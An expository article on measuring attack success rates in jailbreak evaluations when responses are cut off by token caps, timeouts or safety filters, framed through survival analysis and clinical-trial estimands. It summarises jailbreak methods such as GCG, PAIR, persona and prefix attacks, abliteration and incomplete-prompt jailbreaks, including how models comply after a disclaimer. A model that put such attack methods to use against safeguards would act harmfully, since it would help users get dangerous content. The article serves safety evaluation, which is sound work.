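# Scoring harmfulness when model outputs are cut off before they finish

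## What is a cut-off output, and why call it censored?

Researchers test the safety of language models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out text that the model should decline to write, such as instructions for a crime. They count how often these attacks work. Many of the responses behind such counts are cut off, because a length limit, a timeout or a safety filter stopped the model before it finished. These responses still need labels, but one that contains nothing harmful so far is weaker evidence of safety than one that finished without harm. Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients leave a study before it closes. They call such observations censored and have many methods for handling them.

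### How a model writes and stops

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Some evaluators always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), which in principle gives the same text on every run. Others pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts. The interface described in Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* reference can return the most probable candidate tokens at each step, with their probabilities.

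The model's vocabulary includes a stop token. When the software picks it, the model has ended the response by itself. The response has no preset length, so at token 200, the stop token may be ten or two thousand tokens away.

The model never wrote the missing part of a cut-off response, so there is no hidden text for an evaluator to recover. Under random sampling, the response could have continued in several ways from the same point.

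### How an evaluation arrives at a rate

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out a procedure in three steps for a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. An attack method first turns each behaviour into test prompts. The target model then answers each prompt, up to a fixed number of tokens, which they put at 512. Finally a judge labels each answer 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. Their judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model for everything except copyright, where a separate program checks whether protected text appears. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the average of the labels:

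$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_L(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ test prompts, $y$ is the behaviour the attacker wants, $f_L(x_i)$ is the model's response up to $L$ tokens, and $c$ is the judge. (Mazeika and colleagues write $T$ for the number of tokens, but $T$ has another meaning in survival analysis.) The judge receives only the first 512 tokens, which may not be the whole response, so the cap is part of what the rate measures. Whether it should be depends on what the score is meant to estimate.

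An ASR can be a share of goals rather than of responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the attacker has up to $K$ tries at each goal, and the goal counts as a success if any try passes the judge. In one of the paper's experiments, a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times, so the denominator is 50 requests rather than 5,000 responses. A cut-off response can change a request's label only if none of the other 99 responses succeeded.

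Judges differ as much as formulas do. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, distinguishes between human, pattern-matching and language-model judges, and finds no agreed standard. The choice of judge can greatly change the score. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that puts requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. It scored 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing the answers were. They read the 50 final responses from one target model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that many conclusions drawn from ASR comparisons rest on rates that measure different things or measure them badly. Two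 rates can also measure different things because the responses stop at different points.

### How responses get cut off

The most obvious cause of a cut-off output is the token cap, the maximum length the evaluation allows. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), one set of responses from the JailbreakBench benchmark stops at 150 tokens, often mid-sentence. The model's context window, the total length of prompt and response it can handle, is a second cap.

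Timeouts and server errors stop a response from outside the model. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes these from ordinary endings: a failed request returns an HTTP error code in the 400s or 500s, and only a successful response has a stop reason. The evaluator gets partial text if the response was being streamed, and otherwise gets nothing.

A third cause is filtering. A provider can run a separate safety classifier alongside the model and halt the response when the classifier flags it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, this can happen before any output or partway through, and developers should discard whatever text has arrived. That advice is sensible for a product, but an evaluation that follows it loses the only evidence of what the model was writing. Google Cloud's interface leaves the content field empty when a filter blocks a streamed response. Anthropic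 also offers a fallback setting, in which a second model answers after the first model's response is halted. If the developer does not stream the text, the reply omits the first model's partial output, and a script that reads only the final text can attribute the second model's answer to the first.

Reasoning models produce a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI counts these reasoning tokens towards the cap and warns that a response may reach the cap before any visible text appears. The reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 to begin with. Reasoning alone could use all of a 512-token cap.

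Sometimes the model finishes its response but the judge sees only part of it, for instance because a script clips long responses to save money. A similar problem arises in multi-turn conversations when the judge reads only the last turn. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on automated multi-turn attacks, reports figures for three attack methods. Among conversations that a judge had counted as a jailbreak at some turn, between 3.9% and 37.5% ended on a turn that the same judge did not count, depending on the attack, the benchmark and the judge. An evaluator can fix these problems by running the judge again on the full saved text, but that doesn't help if the model never completed the response.

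### What the stop reason records

APIs usually return a field that gives the reason a response ended. Anthropic documents seven values for it, OpenAI's *Chat* reference lists five, and Google Cloud has seventeen, several of them only for images. The table lists the values that matter for text.

| How the response ended | Anthropic | OpenAI (Chat Completions) | Google Cloud (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
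| Natural end | `end_turn` | `stop` | `STOP` |
| Stop sequence chosen by the developer | `stop_sequence` | `stop` | `STOP` |
| Token cap | `max_tokens` | `length` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| Context window full | `model_context_window_exceeded` | no separate value | no separate value |
| Filter | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, `BLOCKLIST`, `SPII`, `RECITATION`, `MODEL_ARMOR` |
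| Tool call or paused tool loop | `tool_use`, `pause_turn` | `tool_calls`, `function_call` (deprecated) | no separate value |
| Faulty tool call, or other cause | no separate value | no separate value | `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`, `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL`, `OTHER` |

OpenAI's newer Responses interface instead marks a response as incomplete and, according to its *Cancel a response* reference, gives one of two reasons, `max_output_tokens` or `content_filter`.

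In these fields, OpenAI and Google use the same value whether the output ended naturally or hit a stop sequence, a string the developer has chosen to halt the output. Evaluators who set stop sequences on those services cannot tell from the field alone whether the model had finished.

The word "refusal" can also mislead. In Anthropic's list, it means that a safety classifier stopped the output. A model that declines in its own words has completed its response, and Google Cloud reports `STOP` for that case in image generation. Filter stops are also easy to miss in the logs because, as Anthropic points out, they are returned as successful responses and do not show up in error rates.

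An output that ends in a tool call is cut off only if the evaluation never returns the tool's result. The model has called a search engine or a program and needs the result to finish its turn.

The lists also change between versions. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*, last updated in May 2026, lists ten values, compared with seventeen in the fuller reference, so a script written for the shorter list can receive a value it doesn't handle.

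### Censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or a machine failure. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017) gives the example of a study that follows six subjects for twelve months. Two have the event, two reach the end of the study without it, and two withdraw or lose contact earlier. For the last four, we know only that the event had not happened when observation ended. Dropping them from the analysis would discard that information, while recording them as never having the event would assume something the study did not show.

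In the usual notation each subject $i$ has an event time $T_i$ and a cut-off time $C_i$. The analyst sees only the earlier of the two, with an indicator of which it was:

$$Y_i = \min(T_i, C_i), \qquad \delta_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T_i \le C_i \text{ (event seen)} \\ 0 & \text{if } T_i > C_i \text{ (cut off first)} \end{cases}$$

A subject with $\delta_i = 0$ is right-censored: the true event time lies somewhere to the right of the observed one.

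For a model's response, time is measured in tokens. $T$ is the onset of harm, the first token at which the response meets the chosen definition of harmful, and $C$ is the token at which the cap, the filter or the fault stopped it. Researchers have applied survival analysis to repeated attacks and to the turns of a conversation, but no study appears to have applied it to the token at which harm begins. This mapping therefore applies textbook statistics to a new problem.

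As a harmless example, suppose the forbidden content is the name of the culprit in a detective novel and the cap is 20 tokens. The model writes: "Certainly! Here is how the novel ends. I will start with the night of the storm, when". If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the output reaches the cap at "when", and the record is $Y = 20$ and $\delta = 0$. The evaluator knows that the culprit's name does not occur in the first 20 tokens and that the cap, not the model, ended the text, but not what would have followed. The model might have named the culprit at token 45, described the storm and then declined to spoil the book, or changed the subject and never named the culprit.

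Existing judging rules would score this response differently. The judge in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) marks a response as unsuccessful if it only promises to do the task. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* uses a judge to separate real answers from broken output. Under its instructions, a response can be valid even if it breaks off mid-sentence, but a bare acknowledgement is invalid even if it looks like the start of a longer answer. Keyword matching would count the response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success, and judges could disagree about whether this response is one. Each rule is a possible way to score the twenty tokens, but none provides information about what would have come next.

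Now suppose the cap is 200 tokens, and the model goes on to describe the storm, says that it would rather not spoil the ending, and stops by itself at token 46. This is a safe ending. It rules out harm in that response, so the event time is infinite by convention, though another sample from the same prompt may still be harmful. Entering the response as $Y = 46$ and $\delta = 0$ would be a mistake, even though again no event occurred, because $\delta = 0$ means that the event may still come at a later token, and there are no later tokens after a natural end.

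Clinical studies make the same distinction between a patient who has moved abroad and may still relapse, and a patient who has died in a road accident and cannot. Statisticians call the death a competing event. The record for each response therefore needs three statuses instead of the textbook indicator's two: harm began, the response ended safely, or something cut it off.

Two other forms of censoring arise when we know that a response is harmful but not exactly where the harm began. If a judge reads only the whole text and labels a 300-token response harmful, the harm could have begun anywhere in those 300 tokens. This is called left censoring. If the judge instead rereads the text every 50 tokens, we know which block of 50 the harm began in, but not where in that block. This is called interval censoring.

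$C$ also depends on what causes the cut-off. A token cap sets $C$ to the same known number for every response, but with a timeout or a filter stop it varies, and the evaluator learns it only when the cut-off happens. Wang and colleagues assume that censoring occurs at random. This assumption fails if a filter reacts to the harm being studied, which is a case of informative censoring.

Engineers call a cut-off response "truncated", as do the providers in their documentation. In statistics, though, truncation means that a case never enters the data, so the analyst has no record that it exists. For example, a star too faint for the telescope is missing from the catalogue. A cut-off response is in the data set, with its length and its text up to that point, which is why the statistical term for it is "censored".

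Both can occur in evaluations. When a filter blocks a prompt, Google Cloud's interface returns no candidate response, only a note about the prompt. A script that loops over the candidates then writes no row for that prompt, and the $N$ in the ASR formula shrinks unnoticed. If the script instead writes a row for every attempt, the blocked prompt is recorded as a response censored at token zero, which carries almost no information but can still be counted.

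## Which quantity should a harmfulness score estimate?

Even after a response is recorded as censored, how to score it depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An ASR may be meant to estimate how often users receive harmful text, how often the model writes harmful text within a fixed length, or how often it would do so if nothing stopped it. These rates would be equal if every response finished within the cap and reached the user in full, but they can differ when responses are cut off.

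An estimand is the quantity a study sets out to learn, and an estimate is the number computed from the data. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this distinction to jailbreaks. They treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an attack success probability, which depends on the success criteria, the range of harmful goals and the conditions of the attack. They list the maximum number of tokens among the settings of the system under test, along with the system prompt and the temperature. They liken comparing mismatched estimands to running a trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The analogy fits token caps closely, because a model tested with a 150-token cap has fewer tokens in which to produce harm than a model tested with a 512-token cap, and a larger sample does not remove that difference.

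### Three probabilities

As before, let $T$ be the onset of harm in the response that the model would write if it reached its natural end, with $T = \infty$ for a safe ending. Let $S$ be the last token that the deployed system shows to the user, with $S = 0$ if it shows nothing. For one response to a prompt from the attack set, the three quantities are:

$$\text{Delivered harm} = P(T \le S)$$

$$\text{Harm within } L \text{ tokens} = P(T \le L)$$

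$$\text{Unsafe completion probability} = P(T < \infty)$$

The probabilities are over both the choice of prompt and the random sampling of tokens, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. The formulas are standard in survival analysis, and only their application to tokens is new.

Harm within $L$ tokens is the cumulative incidence at $L$. It never decreases as $L$ grows and approaches the unsafe completion probability. Delivered harm cannot exceed the unsafe completion probability either, as long as the filter stops the text without changing what came before.

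Suppose an attack draws 100 responses from a model, and 30 would turn harmful if they all ran to completion, 12 by token 200 and 18 later. The product's filter stops 20 of those 30 before the harm begins. Delivered harm is 10%, harm within 200 tokens is 12%, and the unsafe completion probability is 30%. A paper could report any of the three as the model's attack success rate (ASR), even though a better filter would lower only delivered harm and a longer token cap would raise only harm within the cap.

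The unsafe completion probability also has a problem, because some responses have no natural end. A model can repeat itself until its context window is full. The evaluator then needs a rule for where the response ends, such as the point at which the window fills.

### A response that a filter stops

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a filter that halts harmful responses partway. The filter was trained on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with token-level harm labels.

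In the detective novel example, the forbidden content is the culprit's name. The model spends 60 tokens on the setting, then writes a sentence that names the culprit at token 64 and ends at token 80, where such a filter halts the response. The user has watched the text arrive word by word, so $T = 64$ and $S = 80$.

The scores change if the product holds text back until the filter approves it, because the user then sees nothing and $S = 0$. They also change if the evaluator counts only a full solution, with the culprit, the motive and the method, as harmful, because the filter then stopped the response before the harm began.

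| Quantity | Name counts, text streamed | Name counts, text held back | Only full solution counts, text streamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm within 512 tokens | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| Unsafe completion | 1 | 1 | Unknown |

If the name alone counts, the missing text does not matter, because nothing the model might have added would undo the disclosure of the name. (With a 50-token cap, harm within $L$ tokens would be 0.) If only the full solution counts, a score of 0 is correct for the product but is a guess for the model, because the missing text might have completed the solution.

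*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures delivered harm with Harmful Exposure, the number of harmful responses shown to users divided by all incoming turns. Hu and colleagues also compute the harmful share of shown responses, but they do not use it as their main safety measure because, they argue, blocking more traffic can improve it mechanically. That share can also get worse when users receive no additional harm. Suppose a product receives 100 turns and shows a response to each, 10 of them harmful, and then begins to block 50 of the harmless responses. The harmful share of shown responses doubles to 20%, although users receive the same 10 harmful responses. Harmful Exposure stays at 10%. However, Harmful Exposure needs a second measure beside it, because a filter that blocks everything would bring it to zero. Hu and colleagues report it with Usefulness,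 the share of turns that end with a harmless and relevant response on the user's screen.

In their set-up the user sees either a whole response or none of it. With streaming, a user can receive part of a harmful answer, and a yes-or-no score rates one harmful sentence the same as three harmful pages. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) counts the harmful frames that a video system releases before a filter halts it. Without a filter, the system showed an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81. When a video language model checked every chunk, the average was 0.91. The equivalent for text would be the expected number of harmful tokens shown. In the example, the user saw 17 tokens from the culprit's name to the end of the sentence.

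### How clinical trials handle interruptions

Some patients in drug trials stop taking the drug, switch to another one or die, and the measured effect depends on how researchers treat these cases. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies set common standards, addressed this problem in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). Under the guideline, researchers define the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a design and a method of analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration issued the same guideline as non-binding guidance in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

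The guideline's central term is "intercurrent event", meaning an event after the start of treatment that affects how to interpret later measurements or whether they exist. Researchers must state how each kind of intercurrent event enters the estimand, and E9(R1) offers five strategies for doing so. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* uses the example of a trial for a pain treatment in which some patients take extra painkillers against the rules. Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers use these patients' pain scores as they stand. Under the hypothetical strategy, they ask what the scores would have been without the extra painkillers. Under the composite strategy, taking painkillers becomes part of the outcome, for instance by giving those patients a very bad score. The other two strategies in E9(R1) are "while on treatment", which uses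 only what happened before the event, and principal stratum, which looks only at patients who would (or would not) have the event.

The FDA's text distinguishes missing data from intercurrent events. If a trial closes before a patient's outcome is known, the text classes this as administrative censoring, to be handled in the statistical analysis. The same distinction applies to cut-off outputs. A filter in the deployed product causes intercurrent events, because it affects users too. An evaluator's 512-token cap causes administrative censoring if the product has no such cap. The stop reason alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because a response that reaches a cap gets the same value whether the cap is part of the product or only part of the test.

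*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers test AI agents that use tools, is the closest precedent for using E9(R1) in this way. Its list of intercurrent events includes running out of the step or token budget. The outcome there is mainly success at a task. The table applies the five strategies to harmful text, which no published study appears to have done.

| E9(R1) strategy | Applied to a response that stopped early | Quantity |
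|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Score whatever the user ends up with | Delivered harm, if something follows the stop |
| Hypothetical | Score the response as if nothing had stopped it | Unsafe completion probability |
| Composite | Count the stop itself as an outcome, such as a failed attack | A rate that mixes harm with interruptions |
| While on treatment | Score only the text before the stop | Harm within $L$ tokens, if all responses share one cap |
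| Principal stratum | Score only prompts whose responses would finish under every system compared | A rate for a subgroup of prompts |

E9(R1) and *The estimands framework*, a primer on it, both note that the treatment policy strategy does not work for terminal events such as death, because no later measurements exist. A filter stop is terminal in the same sense, unless a fallback model takes over. An evaluator estimating delivered harm can avoid this problem by defining the system under test as the model together with its filter, which makes a filter stop ordinary behaviour of that system. E9(R1) similarly lets researchers include expected changes of medication in the definition of the treatment.

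Researchers who use the hypothetical strategy must state which scenario they mean. "If the filter had not stopped the response" could mean that the filter was off, or that the model had written something that did not trigger the filter. The second reading assumes a safer response. The unsafe completion probability requires the first reading, with the filter off.

Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) criticise parts of E9(R1) in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*. They argue that some hypothetical scenarios, such as denying patients a rescue drug, can never occur in practice, so researchers cannot estimate their effects under reasonable assumptions. This objection is weaker for language models because an evaluator who runs the model can switch off the filter and let the response continue, although an outside tester of a commercial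 service often cannot.

Their criticism of the "while on treatment" strategy applies better to cut-off outputs. They say that the strategy describes what to do with the data but leaves the estimand unspecified, partly because researchers end up measuring different people at different times. If a filter stops one response at token 80 and another at token 900, the share of responses with harm before the stop depends on both the model and the filter, so it does not give the model's own rate at any particular length.

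Hernán and colleagues also describe three ways to handle competing events. A total effect counts the outcome as absent in anyone who has the competing event first. A controlled direct effect is the effect a treatment would have if the competing event were prevented for everyone. A separable direct effect includes only the treatment's effect on the outcome through mechanisms that don't affect the competing event, and it has no counterpart among the three probabilities above. Delivered harm resembles the total effect, since it counts a response as harmless if the filter stops it in time. The unsafe completion probability resembles the controlled direct effect, with the filter as the competing event. It still allows responses to end safely, because ending a response is part of the behaviour being tested.

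Dropping all cut-off responses, which gives the complete-case rate, differs from the principal stratum strategy, though the two can look alike. E9(R1) warns against confusing patients who would stop a treatment if assigned to it with those who did stop on whatever treatment they received. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* describes the usual analysis of patients who completed their assigned treatment as biased. Prompts have an advantage over patients because an evaluator can run every system on the same prompt, but a prompt whose response finishes on one run may not finish on the next. Zhang notes the same problem with agents, where an event such as a tool call belongs to a single run and is not a stable property of the task.

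### Harm that later text cannot undo

The formulas above assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful. This holds if any hazardous content makes a response harmful, but it can fail if the judge evaluates the response as a whole.

Let $h(t)$ be the verdict, 0 or 1, that a perfect judge would give on the first $t$ tokens, and let $N$ be the length of the finished response. If any hazardous content counts, $h$ can change from 0 to 1 but never back, and the finished response is harmful exactly when $T \le N$. For a verdict on the whole response, $h$ can return to 0. If $T$ is the first token at which the verdict is harmful, then

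$$P\big(h(N) = 1\big) \le P(T < \infty)$$

Methods based on onset times estimate the right-hand side, so they overstate the rate of harmful finished responses whenever verdicts reverse.

Reversals happen when a model complies and then withdraws. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reports something close to this in attacks on four open models using GCG, a method that searches for a string of tokens to make the model begin with words like "Sure, here is". The newer models often began that way, then shifted to an incomplete or unfaithful answer. In one example, a model responded to a request about planting a bomb on a plane with mock gardening advice. A judge that saw only the opening could have counted that response as a success.

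A model can also refuse a request and then comply, for instance by supplying the same material as fiction. If any hazardous content makes an output harmful, the only difference in this case is that the harm starts later. Rules that treat an early refusal as final, such as keyword matching, miss it. A "safe" verdict on unfinished text is therefore provisional under either definition, but a "harmful" verdict is provisional only if the definition lets later text reverse it.

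Which definition to use should depend on the kind of harm. Working instructions remain usable even if the model later apologises for them, so any hazardous content should count. A response that makes a hateful claim and then rebuts it should be judged as a whole.

Multi-state models can handle verdicts that reverse, because they follow a case through several states rather than modeling a single event. *Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models* (2026) calls them a natural framework for estimands with recurrent and intercurrent events. A response could move between "harmful so far" and "not harmful so far" until it ends, and the estimand would be the probability that it ends in the harmful state. This would require verdicts at many points in each response, and judges are not equally reliable on fragments.

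### Does an unfinished answer count?

Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response is affirmative, complete and faithful to the request (on-topic, detailed and realistic). They argue that incomplete or unfaithful answers rarely do real harm. They labelled 800 responses by hand and found that existing judges often counted such answers as successes. On Gemma-2, the true success rate was about 10%, but judges put it at up to nearly 40%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are out of date, but the argument does not depend on them.

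This definition makes length limits matter more, because a complete answer is longer than a first hazardous sentence. Zhu and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens. An evaluator who requires a complete answer will count a response cut off at such a limit as a failed attack, whether the model was avoiding the request or was halfway through fulfilling it. Yet a partial answer may be enough for an attacker who knows the rest or can ask the model to continue.

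In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that hitting a length limit is itself a failure. In this capability benchmark, nine models worked on 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service, and three language-model judges scored the results from 0 to 10. Of the 1,602 runs, 258 (16.1%) had truncated transcripts. These runs averaged 2.18, compared with 6.73 for the others, and none was rated fully successful by a majority of the judges. Two models had truncated transcripts on more than half their runs and two had none, so dropping these runs would have raised the scores of the weakest systems.

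Brueckner and colleagues report that the size of a model's context window did not predict truncation. Two models had identical windows of 1,048,576 tokens, but one had no truncated runs and the other had 52.8% of its runs truncated. The model with the smallest window, 262,144 tokens, had 7.9% truncated. The difference lay in how quickly a run used up its window, so truncation depends at least partly on the model's own behaviour. This answers a possible objection that such scores measure window size more than ability.

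In E9(R1)'s terms, this is a composite strategy, and it suits a scientist who needed a finished analysis and did not get one. In a safety test, the same rule would count the truncated run as a failed attack, so a long-winded model would look safer than a concise one. The rule would also ignore any harmful text the model wrote before the limit. Evaluators face a similar choice when a reasoning model runs out of tokens before answering.

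Others may regard the cap as an artefact of the test that should not affect the score. E9(R1) supports this view where only the evaluator imposes the cap, because a benchmark's 512-token limit does not bind an attacker. The target is then the unsafe completion probability, and the text after the cap is missing data. Evaluators must therefore either generate longer responses or make assumptions about text they never saw.

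Some caps belong in the estimand. Zhang notes that a comparison under a common budget answers a legitimate question of its own if researchers fix the budget in advance. Harm within $L$ tokens is a legitimate quantity to estimate when $L$ is a limit that users face. If $L$ is arbitrary, a shared cap favours models that take longer to reach the harmful content.

The choice of quantity should depend on the decision being made. The unsafe completion probability is the relevant figure for a company that releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the company's filter or cap. A company that runs a filtered chatbot needs to estimate both delivered harm, which is what its users receive, and the unsafe completion probability, which reflects what an attacker could obtain by getting past the filter. The HarmBench procedure measures harm within 512 tokens, which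 is a good substitute for the unsafe completion probability only if few responses would first turn harmful after that point.

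## How far do length limits move measured attack success rates?

How much a token cap changes the measured attack success rate depends largely on the judge. Under keyword matching, changing the number of generated tokens has shifted the rate by up to 30%. With a language model judging harmfulness, the only broad test of different caps found little change between 256 and 4,096 tokens, but in another study a 64-token cap made a defence look much stronger than it was. No published study appears to have varied the cap in jailbreak tests of current frontier models.

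### Two results that seem to conflict

While building HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates could by itself change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had relied on keyword matching for refusal phrases and had let models generate different numbers of tokens, which made comparisons between the papers effectively meaningless. They describe their own classifier, which judges the content, as more robust to the number of tokens, and they chose 512 tokens so that the metric could converge.

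Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers still had no consistent standard for length limits a year later. Some papers fixed the number of tokens that the target model generates, and others fixed the number that the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues argue for judging the full response, up to the model's end-of-turn token, because that is closest to how people use chatbots.

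*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) measured the ASR of 15 open models, with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters, at caps of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The test used a validation set of about 1,000 harmful requests. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, had matched about 94% of the reference labels in a separate check. The average ASR varied only a little with the cap and was highest at 2,048 tokens, so the researchers adopted that cap for their main experiment, which uses bandit algorithms to learn by trial and error which of 70 jailbreaks works best on a given model.

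Shukla and colleagues report this result only as an average over the 15 models, which could hide a large change in one of them. If one model's ASR rose by 30 points and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 2 points.

The peak at 2,048 tokens is also odd. The models used greedy decoding, so a response capped at 4,096 tokens should begin with the same text as the one capped at 2,048. If any hazardous content makes a response harmful, a higher cap cannot lower the true rate. The lower figure at 4,096 therefore suggests that the judge changed some verdicts from harmful to harmless when the responses were longer, or that the software did not reproduce the same text.

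### Refusal phrases and harmful content

The two results are compatible, because a keyword rule and a content judge react to different parts of the text. Let $R$ be the token that completes the first refusal phrase, with $R = \infty$ if the response never contains one, and let $T$ be the onset of harm as before. With a cap of $L$ tokens and no judging errors:

$$\text{Keyword ASR} = P(R > L), \qquad \text{Content ASR} = P(T \le L)$$

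The keyword ASR cannot rise as the length limit $L$ grows, because extra text can add a refusal phrase but cannot remove one. The content ASR is the share of outputs that are harmful within the first $L$ tokens, so it cannot fall as $L$ grows, provided that later text cannot undo the harm.

Suppose a model gives 100 responses. It refuses within 50 tokens in 40 of them, and in 20 it makes general remarks before refusing at about token 150. It complies in the other 40, and the harmful content begins before token 64 in 30 of those and at about token 200 in the other 10. With a 64-token cap, the keyword ASR is 60% and the content ASR is 30%. With a 512-token cap, both are 40%. Raising the cap to 4,096 would change neither, so an evaluator who tested only 512 and 4,096 would conclude that length does not matter.

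Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared a keyword rule with WildGuard, a model trained to detect refusals and harmful content, on the same responses. The attack was abliteration, an edit to a model's weights that removes its tendency to refuse, and the prompts were plain harmful requests. Young gave 972 of these prompts to 42 edited models and capped responses at 512 tokens. The keyword rule counted a response as a refusal if any of 33 phrases appeared. On the first 100 tokens, it found an average of 0.5 percentage points more refusals than WildGuard. On the full responses, it found 8.4 points more, which Young attributes to phrases that appeared after token 100. The average gap at 100 tokens was small partly because differences across models cancelled out. The two methods differed significantly on 25 of the 42 models, some in each direction.

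Truncation changed the content judges' results much less. When Young showed them only the first 256 tokens of each response, the share that the HarmBench classifier labelled harmful changed by 1.6 points. WildGuard labelled 32.1% of the truncated responses as refusals, compared with 31.5% of the full responses. The choice of judge affected the results far more than the length did. Among responses in the main study that WildGuard did not label as refusals, the HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% harmful, while WildGuard labelled only 55.8% harmful. Beyer and colleagues also compared two content judges on more than five million responses and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks.

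A response that ends in a refusal can still contain harmful content. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) examines prompts that break off mid-sentence. Models tended to complete the sentence with harmful content and refuse only afterwards. A keyword rule counts such a response as a successful attack if the length cap falls before the refusal and as a failed one if it falls later, even though the harmful sentence is the same. A content judge that counts any hazardous content would score both versions as successes.

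Content judges also differ in how much help a response must give to count as harmful. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, tell their judge to count partial help towards a harmful goal, even with caveats. Shukla and colleagues' judge requires enough information to facilitate the harmful activity. This stricter standard is probably more sensitive to the length cap.

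### When a short cap hides harm

A content judge can still give misleading results if the cap cuts off the response before the harmful part. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence that amplifies a model's internal refusal signal when a detector flags the prompt. The paper's main defence results use a 64-token cap. In a second run with a 256-token cap and 200 responses per condition, attack success against the defended model rose to 17.5% for attacks that dictate the opening of the response and to 55.0% for attacks that assign the model a persona. The undefended model's rates did not change.

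The defended model tended to begin with a disclaimer and then comply, and 64 tokens often covered only the disclaimer. Scoring at that length therefore counted delayed harm as prevented harm. However, the 55.0% figure probably overstates the usable harm, because only 23.5% of the defended responses in the persona test were coherent. If both figures describe the same responses, more than half of the counted successes were incoherent text. The paper also considers a simpler defence, in which the same detector triggers a refusal. The simpler defence's result does not depend on response length, because the detector acts once, on the prompt.

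In other cases, harm appears well within a short cap. *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (2025) tests for "excessive response", in which a model produces content that adds to the risk. With a 128-token cap, the paper's strongest attack succeeded 68.7% of the time on GPT-4o, 71.5% on GPT-4-turbo and 59.7% on Claude 3.7, all of which are now old models. If the judge scored these outputs correctly and later text cannot undo the harm, the most a higher cap could add ranges from 28.5 points on GPT-4-turbo to 40.3 points on Claude 3.7.

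Similar scores at two caps are weak evidence about the text after the higher one. In Young's study, the share of responses that reached the 512-token cap ranged from 17.6% to 87.8% across the edited models, compared with 11.2% to 35.3% across the original models. Refusals are usually short, so the cap mostly cuts off compliant answers. Young warns that judges may rate these partial answers as less harmful, which would understate harmful compliance. The small change between 256 and 512 tokens shows that most verdicts had settled by then, but some of the cut-off responses that still looked harmless could have turned harmful later.

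Reasoning models are the most likely to run out of tokens before they answer. Wang, Yu and Zhang report that a higher cap reduced the share of truncated responses from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, from 95.7% to 8.1%, though they were measuring truncation rather than attack success. Shukla and colleagues tested 15 models, including six reasoning models, with four distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. If all six had scored zero at 256 tokens and 50% at 2,048, that alone would have raised the average attack success rate by 20 points. Since the average varied only a little, these models reached harmful content quickly, the judge counted harmful material in their unfinished reasoning, or changes in other models offset the increase. Separate figures for each model would help show which explanation is right.

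### Models for which length is not a cut-off

Diffusion language models start with a block of masked tokens, whose size the evaluator sets, and fill in the masks over several steps rather than writing from left to right. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) suggests that the permitted length influences what such a model writes because the model can take later positions into account while it fills in earlier ones. Its attack had limited success with about 10 masked tokens, and success often declined again with about 50, when the extra space could fill with irrelevant or meaningless text.

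*A2D* (2025) also reports uneven effects in LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion model, under PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt. After supervised safety training, the ASR was higher at 64 tokens than at 128 or 256. At 256 tokens, another safety-trained version had a higher ASR than even the model without the extra training. The paper used 512 tokens because that length gave consistently high ASRs across the training methods.

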